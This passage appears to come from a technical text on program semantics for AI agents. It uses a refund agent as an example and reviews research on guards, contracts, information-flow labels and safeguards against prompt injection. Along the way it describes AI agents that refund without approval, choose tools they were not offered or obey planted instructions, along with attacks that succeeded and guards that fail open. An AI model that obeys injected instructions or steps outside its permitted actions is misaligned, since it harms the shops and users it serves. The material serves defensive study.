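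The old state "refunded" has become two states because the final state has to include anything an auditor wants to know about the path. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) build this into their theory in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, where kernels run from the start of a policy to its termination and record goal successes and constraint violations as separate events. They reject reward maximisation as a foundation for planning partly because a single expected reward does not show which events the agent might cause.

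### Why a loop needs a least fixed point

The table describes one decision, but the agent keeps deciding until it reaches an ending. Let v be the probability that a run starting from "no approval" ends in a breach. The first decision breaks the rule with probability 0.1. With probability 0.35 the manager refuses and the agent is back where it started, with the same probability v of a breach still ahead. The other outcomes are approval and stopping, and neither can lead to a breach. So

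v = 0.1 + 0.35v,

which gives v = 0.1/0.65 = 2/13, or about 0.154. The agent breaks the approval rule in roughly two runs out of thirteen.

Dexter Kozen's 1981 semantics of probabilistic programs generalises this reasoning to every program with loops. Each command stands for a function that takes a distribution over states and returns another. Running commands in sequence composes their functions, a random choice adds the weighted results of its branches, and a conditional splits the distribution and sends each part to its own branch. The function for a loop must satisfy an equation that contains the same function. In this equation, finished runs stay as they are, and unfinished runs go through the body once and then through the whole loop again.

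Such an equation can have several solutions. Suppose the agent always asks and the manager always refuses. The equation for v then becomes v = v, and every number solves it, although the right answer is plainly 0, since a run that goes on for ever never issues a refund. Kozen's semantics therefore takes the *least* solution, which counts only what happens after finitely many steps. (For the original refund agent the choice makes no difference, because its equation has only one solution.)

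Starting with 0 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side gives the sequence 0, 0.1, 0.135, 0.14725 and so on, which approaches the least solution, 2/13, from below. The value after n applications is the exact probability of a breach for an agent that the harness cuts off after n decisions. The following table shows the results of the same iteration for all the endings.

| Decisions allowed | Refunded in breach | Refunded with approval | Stopped | Cut off |
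|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.315 | 0.305 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.14725 | 0.42525 | 0.34175 | 0.08575 |
| No limit | 0.154 | 0.485 | 0.362 | 0 |

A step limit is a poor safeguard here. A limit of three steps reduces breaches only from 15.4% to 14.7% of runs, while reducing properly approved refunds from 48.5% to 42.5%. Most of the risk comes from the first decision, which any useful limit must still allow.

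In the rows with a limit, the probabilities of the three proper endings add up to less than one. Such a distribution is called a *subdistribution*, and the missing part is the probability that the run reaches no final result. Subdistributions are needed even without a limit, because some programs may run for ever, and it can be hard to tell which. Dahlqvist and colleagues give the example of a program that wanders at random over a grid until it returns to its starting point. It halts with probability one on a two-dimensional grid but with probability less than one on a three-dimensional grid, and the difference is not obvious from the program text.

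*Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures* (Haase, Batz and colleagues, 2026) develops an older alternative that computes the expected number of visits to each state. The refund agent starts in "no approval" and returns there with probability 0.35 after each visit, so the expected number of visits n satisfies n = 1 + 0.35n, which gives n = 20/13. It visits "approval" 7/13 times on average. A run therefore takes an average of 27/13 decisions, or about 2.1, and the shop can multiply that by the price of a model call to get the average cost of a run. Each visit to "no approval" leads directly to a breach with probability 0.1, so the breach probability for a run is 0.1 × 20/13 = 2/13.

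The method needs only one starting distribution, whereas Kozen's equation covers all of them at once. Haase and colleagues' software generates a candidate formula for the visit counts and checks whether it solves the equation. The software can't succeed for every loop, because no algorithm can compute the exact output distribution of all loops.

### Agreement with the step rules

We can also find the breach probability by adding up the probabilities of individual runs. The agent may issue the refund at once (0.1), after one refusal (0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035), after two (0.01225), and so on. The total is again 2/13, and the partial sums are the approximations from the table, so the operational and denotational semantics agree for this agent.

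A theorem that the operational and denotational semantics agree for every program in a language is usually called an *adequacy* theorem. It lets a proof use whichever semantics is more convenient. *Program Synthesis and Linear Operator Semantics* (2014) represents one step of a program as a linear operator, which for a finite agent is a matrix like the closed-loop table. Applying the operator repeatedly gives, in the limit, the same input-output function as Kozen's equations, once one discards information about intermediate program points. *An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation* (2025) proves adequacy for programs whose random outputs also depend on time. *Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2026) shows that the small-step rules of its typed language form a kernel whose outputs are subdistributions. The ordinary laws of composition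 therefore apply to single steps as well, which is useful in adequacy proofs.

### Composing agents and comparing them

Composition lets a shop treat a whole agent as one part of a larger system. The shop needs only the bottom row of the table of endings to predict what happens downstream of the refund agent. Suppose one in five customers whose run ended in "stopped" comes back once and starts a new run. The second runs add 0.362 × 0.2 × 0.154, or about 0.011, to the breach probability, which rises to 0.165. Ringstrom and Schrater chain their start-to-termination kernels in the same way to plan over long horizons. They assume a known transition kernel on a discrete set of states, which language-model agents seldom have.

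The semantics also lets us define when two policies are equal. The strictest definition requires the same probabilities for every action after every history. Almost no two trained models would meet it, and some of their differences would lie in histories that no run can reach. A looser definition compares only how the two closed loops end, so its result depends on the environment. For example, two refund agents that differ only in how they react to a manager's refusal would count as equal in a shop where the manager always agrees.

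*Bisimulation* is a more robust form of equality. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same probabilities to the same visible events and those events lead to states that are again bisimilar. In the refund table, "refused once" and "refused twenty times" are bisimilar by construction, so one row can stand for both. Zhang proves a related theorem about simplified descriptions. If a mapping from every detailed state to a simplified one preserves rewards and transition probabilities, then a policy has the same expected reward in either description.

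However, Zhang's theorem assumes a policy that consults only the simplified state, whereas a language model reads the entire history. One can avoid this problem by treating the closed loop, which includes the policy, as the system to simplify. The condition is then hard to meet, because all histories without approval must lead to the same probabilities of what comes next, whatever the customer wrote.

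Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, looks for structure inside the model as well. Wang separates an "intelligence phase", in which the model plans a workflow, from an "execution phase", in which agents carry it out. The paper breaks transformers, the networks behind language models, into twenty kinds of atomic action, such as adding, multiplying, averaging and looking up a position. In its *category* of transformers, the objects are collections of labelled actions with an order of execution, and the arrows are maps between them that respect labels and order. This definition records the order in which actions must happen but does not include probabilities. Since the arrows may rename labels, it also captures a network's wiring better than its trained weights. Two models could therefore have the same wiring even if only one of them ever asks for approval.

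The definition also assumes that the order of execution can be built by putting actions in series and in parallel. Whether this holds depends on the size of the actions. In most language models, the output at the first position in a text depends only on the first input, while the output at the second position depends on both inputs. Wang's condition rules out this pattern. Wang's actions can avoid the problem by operating on whole sequences, but this hides how the positions influence each other.

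### How far apart two policies are

A model update will probably change the policy at least slightly, so a shop needs to measure the distance between the old and new policies. A common measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the two policies are at most ε apart after every history, their distributions over runs of n decisions are at most nε apart. With ε = 0.01 and n = 20, the bound is 0.2, so two policies that are nearly identical at each decision might still differ by up to 20 percentage points in how often they break a rule.

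Zhang obtains bounds that do not grow with the length of the run. The theory concerns *discounted* reward, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ below one. The expected reward solves an equation in which it appears on both sides, as v does above. Discounting guarantees exactly one solution, because each application of the right-hand side shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions by a factor of γ. Zhang interprets solving this equation as closing a feedback wire on a component, and shows how components combine. When two components act one after the other, each application of the right-hand side of their joint equation shrinks the gap by a factor of γ².

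If two such equations differ by at most ε and each shrinks gaps to at most κ times their size, their solutions differ by at most ε/(1 − κ). The refund agent's equation meets this condition with κ = 0.35, even without discounting. Suppose retraining raises the probability of an immediate breach from 0.1 to 0.12 and lowers the probability of stopping by the same amount. The bound on the change in v is then 0.02/0.65, or about 0.031. This equals the actual change, from 0.154 to 0.185.

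Zhang's main comparison theorem extends this to a component inside a larger system. The bound becomes Lε/(1 − κ), where L measures how much the surrounding system can amplify a difference. The theorem requires the rest of the system to stay the same and the component to appear in it only once. It does not cover a harness that uses the same model as both planner and reviewer, although one could replace the two uses one at a time and add the bounds.

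The bounds can be much looser for simplified descriptions. If we use the old table as an approximate description of the same retrained agent, with a discount of γ = 0.9, Zhang's formula allows an error of up to 0.632 in the discounted breach probability, while the true error is about 0.029. Merging the states "refunded in breach" and "stopped", which no longer matter once the run is over, lowers the bound to 0.2, which is still too weak to reassure a shop.

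Discounting is also questionable for safety because it gives later breaches less weight. With γ = 0.9, the refund agent's breach probability comes out as 0.146 instead of 0.154. That may suit a sum of money, but not a promise never to break a rule. Zhang therefore adds a second version of the theory for risks and resource limits, which uses least fixed points and iteration from the bottom, as Kozen does. This version also includes a method for bounding the answer without solving the equation, which becomes a proof rule in axiomatic semantics.

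These theorems assume the kernels are already known, and Zhang claims no experimental result. The paper also covers agents that cannot see the full state of the world. In that case the policy acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden states, but updating a belief correctly requires exact kernels for both the world and the observations.

### LLMbda: conversations with labels

Most of the kernels so far came from small tables, but LLMbda, the calculus whose interpreter is written in Lean, applies denotational semantics to programs that call a real language model. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, designed it to defend against *prompt injection*, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in data it was only meant to read.

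The state of an LLMbda program is its conversation with the model, a list of prompts and replies. Four commands act on it:

- `send` adds a prompt to the conversation.
- `recv` draws a reply that may depend on the whole conversation, adds it, and runs it as code.
- `fork` runs an expression on a copy of the conversation and then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

A refund agent could use `fork` and `clear` together to have the model read a customer's email in a side conversation. The email's text would then never enter the conversation where the model plans its actions.

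Every value also carries a label, such as U for untrusted or S for secret. A value computed from several others inherits all their labels. The interpreter also tracks influence through decisions, so if a program chooses between two branches based on untrusted data, everything it computes in the chosen branch is untrusted too. The conversation has its own label, which every later reply inherits. A tool can check labels before it acts. For instance, the shop's payment function could halt the program if the recipient's account number is labelled U.

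The meaning of a program is a subdistribution over final results. Each terminating run uses a finite list of sampled replies, and its weight is the product of their probabilities. The probability of a final result is the sum of the weights of all the lists that lead to it. These probabilities can total less than 1, and the missing probability covers runs that never end and runs halted by a failed label test.

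### What untrusted input cannot influence

The central theorem about LLMbda concerns *noninterference*, which for trust means that untrusted input cannot influence trusted output. Ideally, if two inputs to a probabilistic program differed only in their untrusted parts, the trusted parts of the output would have the same distribution. LLMbda doesn't satisfy this, because untrusted data can affect whether a program finishes. The usual compromise is a *termination-insensitive* guarantee, which permits only that influence.

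To combine this compromise with probabilities, Garby and colleagues first tried comparing the output distributions among the runs that finish, but found that this gives the wrong definition. Suppose an agent decides at random between refunding and refusing, and a malicious email makes some of the refusing runs hang. The share of refunds among the runs that finish then goes up, although the email changed nothing except termination.

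Their definition instead requires the subdistributions to be *compatible*. Two subdistributions are compatible if a third, whose probabilities sum to at most 1, gives every outcome at least as much probability as each of the two does. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Refund | Refuse | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless email | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Malicious email | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
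| Larger of the two | 0.60 | 0.35 | |

The bottom row adds up to 0.95, so the two are compatible, and differences in termination alone could explain the gap. If one email led to a refund with probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability 0.1, and the other led to each with probability 0.5, the larger probabilities for each outcome would add up to 1.4. That is above 1, so the email would have influenced the decision itself.

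For programs that always finish, compatibility implies equality. Otherwise, the statistical distance between the two outputs is at most the average probability of getting no result. In the table, this bound is 0.125 and the actual distance is 0.075. Garby and colleagues derived their definition from a general recipe, then found that Smith and Alpízar had proposed essentially the same property for a simpler language.

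The proof constructs the dominating subdistribution using a second semantics, called the *skipping semantics*. This semantics follows the normal rules but replaces a computation with a dummy value when a label shows that the observer may not see its result. Skipping never lowers the probability of any outcome that the observer can see, since a skipped computation can't hang. The skipping semantics also gives the same result for both inputs, since it never uses the parts in which they differ, and its probabilities never add up to more than one. It therefore produces a single subdistribution that dominates both original distributions.

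The theorem holds for every program in the calculus, including agents that write and run their own code, regardless of how the harness parses replies. But it covers only flows that the interpreter tracks. Garby and colleagues found that existing defences can leak at the boundary between tracked and untracked code, and that small leaks add up if an outside program keeps restarting the agent. LLMbda agents therefore keep their retry loop inside the calculus.

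### Deliberate relabelling

Strict tracking also blocks legitimate work. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the account number has to come from the file, which is untrusted. LLMbda therefore has a command, `endorse`, that relabels a value as trusted. Each use is visible in the program text, so a reviewer can find every place where the agent relaxes the rules.

Endorsing a value deliberately weakens the guarantee about trust. A second theorem shows that neither endorsement nor an attacker's choice of untrusted input can make secrets flow to public outputs, except through termination. A programmer can also limit the damage by endorsing only values from a small set. If the agent picks one of eight categories for a customer's complaint, an attacker who controls the complaint can influence at most three bits.

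### From the theorem to the running program

Garby and colleagues also proved that their Lean interpreter agrees with the denotation. The interpreter is an ordinary function that takes as input an *oracle*, a table with one reply for each combination of call number and conversation. If someone draws the whole table at random and then runs the interpreter, the distribution of results equals the denotation's sum over sampled replies. In live use, the oracle fetches each reply from the model's service when the interpreter looks it up. The machine-checked proofs therefore cover the program that calls the model, but not the code that makes the network request.

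The agreement theorem assumes that each conversation has a fixed probability distribution over replies and that replies are drawn independently. A service that stores and repeats its answers may not meet the second assumption. The noninterference theorem holds for any fixed distribution, so it covers badly trained models as well as good ones. Garby and colleagues list as a further limitation that their calculus treats all tools and data sources as part of the program.

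### Results on AgentDojo

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda to test whether an agent can still be useful under such strict rules. Randori drafts a plan and tries it out on an artificial bank, so that failed attempts don't bring untrusted data into the conversation. It then runs the finished plan on the real accounts. They tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which combine each of 16 user tasks with 9 attacks, and ran everything three times. They compared it with CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans without seeing untrusted data and another reads that data but cannot call tools. The table gives the share of user tasks completed, with 95% intervals in percentage points.

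| Agent | Model | Without attacks | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% ± 18.9 | 65.0% ± 6.7 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% ± 22.0 | 59.5% ± 6.2 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% ± 23.4 | 71.1% ± 7.7 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% ± 21.4 | 72.2% ± 7.4 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 30.0% ± 8.1 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 41.5% ± 7.9 |

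Randori also ran on a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, with results close to those for GPT-5.2. Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori matches CaMeL without checks and is roughly twice as useful as CaMeL with checks. With only 16 tasks, the intervals for runs without attacks are so wide that even those for 75% and 37.5% overlap. The difference is clearer in the runs under attack, where Randori does far better than CaMeL with checks. But it may well do worse than CaMeL without checks, since their intervals for MiMo-v2.5 barely touch. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish, and the table leaves those out.

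Attacks succeeded in 2 of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, however, the attack needs a tool that the agent's plan would not normally use, so planning before reading the data is usually enough to stop it. The remaining combinations account for 423 runs and both successes. Both occurred with GPT-5.2, for which the 95% interval for the share of attacks that Randori resists in these combinations is 90% to 99.8%. They involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies and the attacker has replaced the file. The agent had endorsed the file's contents, so the labels could not stop the attack. Removing `endorse` stops it but also causes some legitimate tasks to fail. Completion without attacks fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

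With CaMeL's checks off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 completed runs. Since the architecture resists nearly all of these attacks without label checks, the benchmark is weak evidence of what the labels add, and the main support for LLMbda is its theorem.

### A function that nobody can write down

LLMbda's theorems don't give the probability that an agent approves a particular refund, because they leave the model's probabilities as a symbol in the formulas. For the refund agent, we can still use such symbols to calculate the overall breach probability. It is p/(1 − q), where p is the probability of an immediate breach and q is the probability that the agent asks and the manager refuses. An auditor who knows only that p is between 0.08 and 0.12 and q is between 0.3 and 0.4 can conclude that the overall breach probability is between 0.114 and 0.2. With a real language model, p and q can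 differ after every history, so this formula no longer applies.

A model's weights and sampling procedure together determine the probability of every completion after every prompt. A computer can calculate this probability for any one prompt and completion, but there are far too many pairs to list in a table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens each.

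The network's arithmetic is an exact and far shorter description, but it does not support the kind of reasoning that gave 2/13. Kozen's method works because the text of a program shows its branches and loops, and each of them contributes a term that a person can interpret. A network consists of layers of multiplications and additions, none of which corresponds to "ask the manager if there is no approval". Some researchers try to recover a simpler program that behaves like the network. Without one, the model's kernel remains an unknown in the equations, and an auditor can estimate its values only at the histories that somebody has tried.

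## Axiomatic semantics: what can be proved before and after each action

Nobody can write down a language model's kernel, but we can still prove a property of an agent if the proof holds for every possible kernel. Axiomatic semantics suits such proofs because it treats a model call as a command, and the assertion after the call can be chosen to hold for any reply.

### Hoare's rules

Hoare's 1969 article contained an axiom for assignments and rules for sequences, loops and logical consequence. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, present them in today's notation, in which the claims above a line imply the triple below it:

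```
Assignment     {P with t in place of x}  x := t  {P}

Sequence       {P} C {R}     {R} D {Q}
               -----------------------
               {P} C; D {Q}

Consequence    P implies P'     {P'} C {Q'}     Q' implies Q
               ---------------------------------------------
               {P} C {Q}

Loop           {I and B} C {I}
               ------------------------------
               {I} while B do C {I and not B}
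```

The assignment axiom works backwards from the result. For `amount` to be at most 100 after the command `amount := amount + 5`, `amount + 5` must be at most 100 before it. The sequence rule joins two proofs at a shared assertion R. The consequence rule allows a proved result to be restated with a stronger assumption or a weaker conclusion. In the loop rule, I is an *invariant*, an assertion that every pass through the loop preserves. If it holds before the loop starts, it holds after any number of passes.

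Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0. While y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. For x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) goes from (17, 0) through (12, 1) and (7, 2) to (2, 3), and the equation holds each time. When the loop ends, r is also smaller than y, so q and r are the correct quotient and remainder.

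If y is 0, the loop runs for ever, and the triple holds only because it places no condition on endless runs. The invariant still holds after every pass, and *Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics* (2026) notes that loop invariants constrain endless runs in this way in general. An agent's promise never to pay without approval also covers runs that never end, so it has to follow from the invariant, not just from the assertion at the end of the program.

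### A guard around an arbitrary model

Here is the refund agent as a program, with the guard "approved, or amount at most $100" in front of the payment:

```
paid := no;  approved := no;  running := yes;
while running do
    reply := any text at all;
    case reply of
        request for approval:  if the manager agrees then approved := yes
        refund:                if approved or amount <= 100
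                               then (paid := yes; running := no)
        anything else:         running := no
```

The third line replaces the model and, like the transition rules, allows any text as a reply. *A foundational characterization of Hoare Logic* (2026) includes sound rules for the two features the proof needs. If a program may run either of two commands, it is enough to prove the triple for each. If a command runs only after a test succeeds, the proof can use the tested condition as an assumption.

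The invariant I is "paid = no, or approved = yes, or amount ≤ 100". It holds at the start, because nothing has been paid. Infinitely many replies are possible, but they lead to only four cases.

| Case | What can change | Why I still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Request for approval | `approved` may become yes | I holds whenever `approved` is yes |
| Refund, guard passes | `paid` becomes yes | The guard has just established that `approved` is yes or the amount is at most 100 |
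| Refund, guard fails | Nothing | I held before |
| Anything else | `running` becomes no | I does not mention `running` |

Every pass preserves I, so the loop rule implies that I holds throughout every run. For the $150 order, `amount ≤ 100` is false, so the agent pays only if `approved` is yes. The proof uses no fact about the model, so it holds for every model.

The earlier proof from the transition rules reached a similar result by looking through the history for "granted". The axiomatic version replaces the history with three variables, and it also provides a way to calculate the guard. The *weakest precondition* of a command C and an assertion Q is the least demanding condition before C that ensures Q afterwards. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in 1975, and Apt and Olderog think that Hoare's backward-running assignment axiom probably influenced him. (Dijkstra also required the command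 to finish. The "liberal" version used here does not.)

We find the weakest precondition of `paid := yes` for the invariant I by replacing `paid` with yes in I. This gives "yes = no, or approved = yes, or amount ≤ 100". The first part is false, which leaves "approved = yes, or amount ≤ 100", exactly the guard. Any weaker guard would allow some forbidden payment, while a stronger one, such as "approved" alone, would also be safe but would block small refunds that the shop's rules allow.

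When the program does not control a choice, the weakest precondition has to cover every option. Without the guard, the model might choose "refund" at any time, so the condition "approved, or amount at most $100" would have to hold before every model call. It doesn't hold when the run for the $150 order begins, so the proof fails there.

This calculation is not mechanical for loops, because someone has to supply the invariant. *A Genetically Modified Hoare Logic* (2015) notes that no algorithm can find the weakest invariant for every loop. This is often a minor problem for guards, because the rule being enforced can itself serve as the invariant, as it did here.

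### What the guard proof leaves out

Like the proof from the transition rules, this proof does not show that the agent is useful. The invariant holds even for a model that pays $90 to anyone who asks, because the rules do not require the customer to deserve the money.

Both proofs also assume that the record of the manager's approval is accurate. Someone has to check who can write to that record, and whether an approval for one order could count for another. Similarly, if the model's reply contains the sum to pay, the guard must test that sum and not the one in the order record.

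Finally, the proof covers only the commands in the program, where a single line sets `paid` to yes. If the real agent can also issue store credit, or has a command shell on a machine that stores the payment service's password, the proof needs a case for each of these tools. A shell is especially hard to cover because an arbitrary model may type any command, including one that pays. The proof fails unless the harness prevents the shell from accessing the password.

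An experiment in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) shows how a correct proof can coexist with unsafe actions. Koomullil built a gate for an agent that manages files. Before each tool call, the gate tests conditions such as "the path lies inside the permitted folder" and "the run has not used up its budget of deletions". The proof assistant Lean checked a proof that every step of a run that passes the gate satisfies its declared conditions.

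Koomullil then inserted 18 unsafe calls into the runs, because GPT-5, the model behind the agent, almost never made such calls in response to planted instructions. The gate blocked 12 of them, and a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of 6 harmless calls that delete or change files. The gate fell well short of the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance. Five of the six unsafe calls it let through were deletions within the budget, and the sixth moved a recently changed file, an action for which the task had no age condition. No call that broke a declared condition got through, so the theorem was not violated. The sample is small and Koomullil wrote the unsafe calls by hand, so the block rates mean little outside this test.

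### Assertions that are expected values

The guard proof does not apply to the original refund agent, which has no guard and sometimes breaks the rule. To bound how often this happens, we need assertions with numerical values. Dexter Kozen developed a calculus of such assertions for probabilistic programs in the 1980s. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan later extended it to programs that combine known probabilities with choices that nobody can predict.

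In this calculus, an assertion gives each state a number instead of true or false. The counterpart of the weakest precondition is the expected value of that number after the command has run. To find the probability of a breach, we assign 1 to the final state "refunded in breach" and 0 to every other final state. The expected value at the start of a run is then that probability.

The loop rule for upper bounds also needs a guess, which plays the part of the invariant. We give every state a value and check that no value is lower than the expected value one decision later. For the refund agent, we guess 0.16 for "no approval" and 0 for "approval". From "no approval", the agent commits a breach with probability 0.1 and returns to the same state with probability 0.35. (The other outcomes have value 0.) The expected value after one decision is therefore

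0.1 + 0.35 × 0.16 = 0.156.

This is below 0.16, so 0.16 is a proven upper bound on the probability of a breach. The guess 0.15 fails, because 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.1525, which is above 0.15. It is too low to be an upper bound, since the exact probability is the fixed point 2/13, or about 0.154.

The rule works because the check can be repeated at each decision. After any number of decisions, the probability that a breach has happened, plus 0.16 times the probability that the agent is still in "no approval", is at most 0.16. The second term is never negative, so the probability of a breach is at most 0.16 however long the run continues. The rule doesn't require solving an equation, which is useful for large systems where checking a guess is much easier than finding the exact answer.

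A guess can fail the check even if every number in it is a true bound. If we guess 0.2 for "no approval" and a needlessly high 0.5 for "approval", the expected value from "no approval" is 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.345, which exceeds the guessed 0.2. Lowering the value for "approval" to 0, the true probability, fixes the proof. Ordinary invariants have the same problem, since a true assertion may be too weak to prove that it still holds after a pass through the loop.

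Proving a lower bound also requires an argument that the run ends. A shop might want to prove that at least 48% of runs end in an approved refund. The check succeeds because 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.48 = 0.483, which is above 0.48. But the bound follows only because the refund agent stops with probability one. If the agent always asks and the manager always refuses, the run never ends, and even a guess of 1 passes the same check although no customer gets a refund.

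The calculation of 0.16 depends on the model's probabilities, which the guard proof does not use, but upper limits on them are enough. If, after every history without approval, the chance of an immediate breach is at most 0.1 and the chance of a refused request is at most 0.35, then 0.16 remains a valid bound, even for a policy that depends on the whole history. But no finite test can establish limits for every history, and one cleverly worded email might raise the chance of an immediate breach from 0.1 to nearly 1. Proving that the model stays within such limits would require analysing the network's internals.

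McIver and Morgan's extension allows some choices to have probabilities and others to be arbitrary. Suppose we trust the model's numbers but know nothing about the manager. For an upper bound, we assume the manager makes the worst decision each time, which is to refuse. The value 1/3 passes the check, because 0.1 + 0.7 × 1/3 = 1/3. The agent's breach rate is therefore at most 1/3 under any manager, about twice the rate under the manager who grants half of all requests.

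### Contracts on every tool

A precondition paired with a postcondition is often called a *contract*, and any tool can have one. For coding agents, *StateMirror* (2026) defines a hallucinated tool call as one with at least one precondition that is false in the workspace at the time of the call. A program can therefore detect such a call before it runs by checking its preconditions, without judging the model's reasoning.

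*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete harness built around contracts. The harness keeps a trusted symbolic state, which is a table of named and typed facts that the agent has established. When the model requests a tool, the harness retrieves suitable candidates and discards those whose preconditions fail in the trusted state. It runs one of the remaining tools and checks the result against that tool's postcondition. If the result passes, the harness adds it to the trusted state. Otherwise it discards the result and tries the next candidate.

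Liu and colleagues tested this design on MCP-Universe, a benchmark in which agents work with live tool servers. The table gives the average success rate over three kinds of task: navigation, managing code repositories and financial analysis. ToolChain* is the strongest alternative they compared it with.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolChain* | 51.5% | 34.2% |
| ToolGate | 57.0% | 38.0% |
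| ToolGate without preconditions | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| ToolGate without postconditions | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| ToolGate without either | 37.6% | 27.2% |

The contracts rejected 29.4% of all tool calls, 17.6% through preconditions and 11.8% through postconditions. The most common reasons were values the model had invented (8.4%) and empty results (6.3%), which a service may return with a success code. Postconditions contributed more to the success rate than preconditions did, probably because an agent that mistakes an empty result for progress continues in the wrong direction.

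The large drop without any contracts is good evidence that they help this harness. The lead over ToolChain* is less certain, because GPT-5.2's lead amounts to only two of the benchmark's 33 repository tasks and two of its 40 financial tasks, and Liu and colleagues give no error margins. The benchmark measures whether agents complete tasks, not whether they respect rules such as the approval limit.

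The design has a serious weakness for tools with side effects, because the harness tests the postcondition after the tool has run. In one of ToolGate's worked examples, the harness rejects a weather report that lacks the humidity and calls another service, which does no harm. But if a payment service sends the money and returns a receipt with a missing field, the trusted state will not record the payment, and the harness may pay again through another tool. For payments, deletions and messages, every essential condition has to be in the precondition.

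The printed algorithm also tests the precondition before it generates the tool's arguments. A refund guard could not work that way, since it needs to know the amount. (The rejections for invented values suggest that the actual program tests at least some arguments first.)

According to ToolGate's soundness theorem, only results that pass their postconditions enter the trusted state, provided each contract is correct. An appendix defines the weakest precondition as the condition under which an acceptable result exists, whereas Dijkstra's definition requires every possible result to be acceptable. The two definitions agree for a tool that always gives the same result in the same situation, but a live service may return an unacceptable result even when an acceptable one exists.

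### What agents check in practice

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the contracts around model calls in 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. It identifies 496 call sites, where the program sends a request to a model and uses the reply, and treats each call as the command C in a triple {P} C {Q}. Because the code does not determine the model's reply, Q holds only if the surrounding program enforces it.

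Weng and colleagues collected 5,017 constraints that the programs place on these calls and sorted them into three levels of assurance.

| Level | Example for the refund agent | What breaks it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt only | The prompt tells the model to ask a manager first | The model errs or follows planted text | 21.9% |
| Checked in code | The guard tests for approval before paying | A bug in the check | 70.5% |
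| Impossible by lack of capability | The agent has no payment tool until a manager approves | Another tool that can also pay | 7.6% |

Many of the checks counted in these shares only keep the program running. After a call, the most common checks extract the usable part of a reply (557 constraints) or handle errors and retries (479). Only 114 test whether a value is on a permitted list or within a range. The programs also rely on the prompt alone to enforce 268 constraints on the form of a reply, such as a maximum number of items, although code could easily check them.

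To find missing checks, Weng and colleagues needed a standard that did not come from the code. One AI agent described what each call had to achieve. Another agent, which never saw the code, derived constraints from that description, and humans reviewed them. This produced 2,699 expected constraints, and the programs failed to meet 63% of them. The usual fault was a check that covered only some values or paths. At 82% of the call sites, the program ran checks both before and after the call, but only 26 of the 492 sites with expected constraints (5.3%) met all of them. The median site met a third of its expected constraints.

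Two of the cases show how a program can bypass its own guard, so counting guards does not establish that forbidden actions are blocked. Gemini CLI has an optional component that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security rule. The component allows the call if the request fails or the reply is empty or unreadable. In Skyvern, a browser agent, one component correctly refused a forbidden click in every test, but the code that performs the clicks never reads that decision.

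Weng and colleagues traced all 1,697 gaps to the code that uses the model's output and found that 83% had no security consequence, so the 63% figure does not measure danger. For 114 gaps, the missing constraint would have stopped or narrowed an attack. These gaps came from 60 distinct defects, and Weng and colleagues triggered 38 of the defects in tests. One of the 38 needed no attacker, because in all five runs the agent JARVIS chose a tool it had not been offered. Small code changes stopped the original exploit for all 38 and closed 23 of them completely.

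The expected contracts are judgements about what each call needs, and other analysts might write different ones. Most of the tests used a single substitute model instead of each agent's usual one, so they show that a defect can cause harm but not how often it would. For 15 of the 22 defects that never triggered, the model or its hosting service refused to produce the harmful output. Weng and colleagues warn against relying on these refusals, because a replacement model may not refuse.

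### When contracts add up to a guarantee

In classical programs, contracts combine through the sequence rule. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) explains that the caller of a function must establish the function's precondition and may then rely on its postcondition, so each function can have its own proof, and together the proofs cover the whole program.

The model chooses the order in which an agent's tools run, so a proof can't rely on a fixed order. The solution is an invariant shared by all the tools. If each tool preserves the invariant whenever the tool's precondition holds, then every sequence of tools preserves it, including sequences nobody anticipated. Adding a tool then requires only one more proof. The guard proof for the refund agent had this form.

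The method fails when the contracts do not express the intended rule. Suppose a new version of the refund agent can continue after a payment. It could then pay $75 twice for the $150 order without approval, and each payment would satisfy "amount at most $100", even though the shop wants to limit the total for an order. If `paid` is the running total for the order, the right invariant is "approved, or paid ≤ 100". Working backwards through `paid := paid + amount` gives the correct guard, "approved, or paid + amount ≤ 100", which blocks the second payment.

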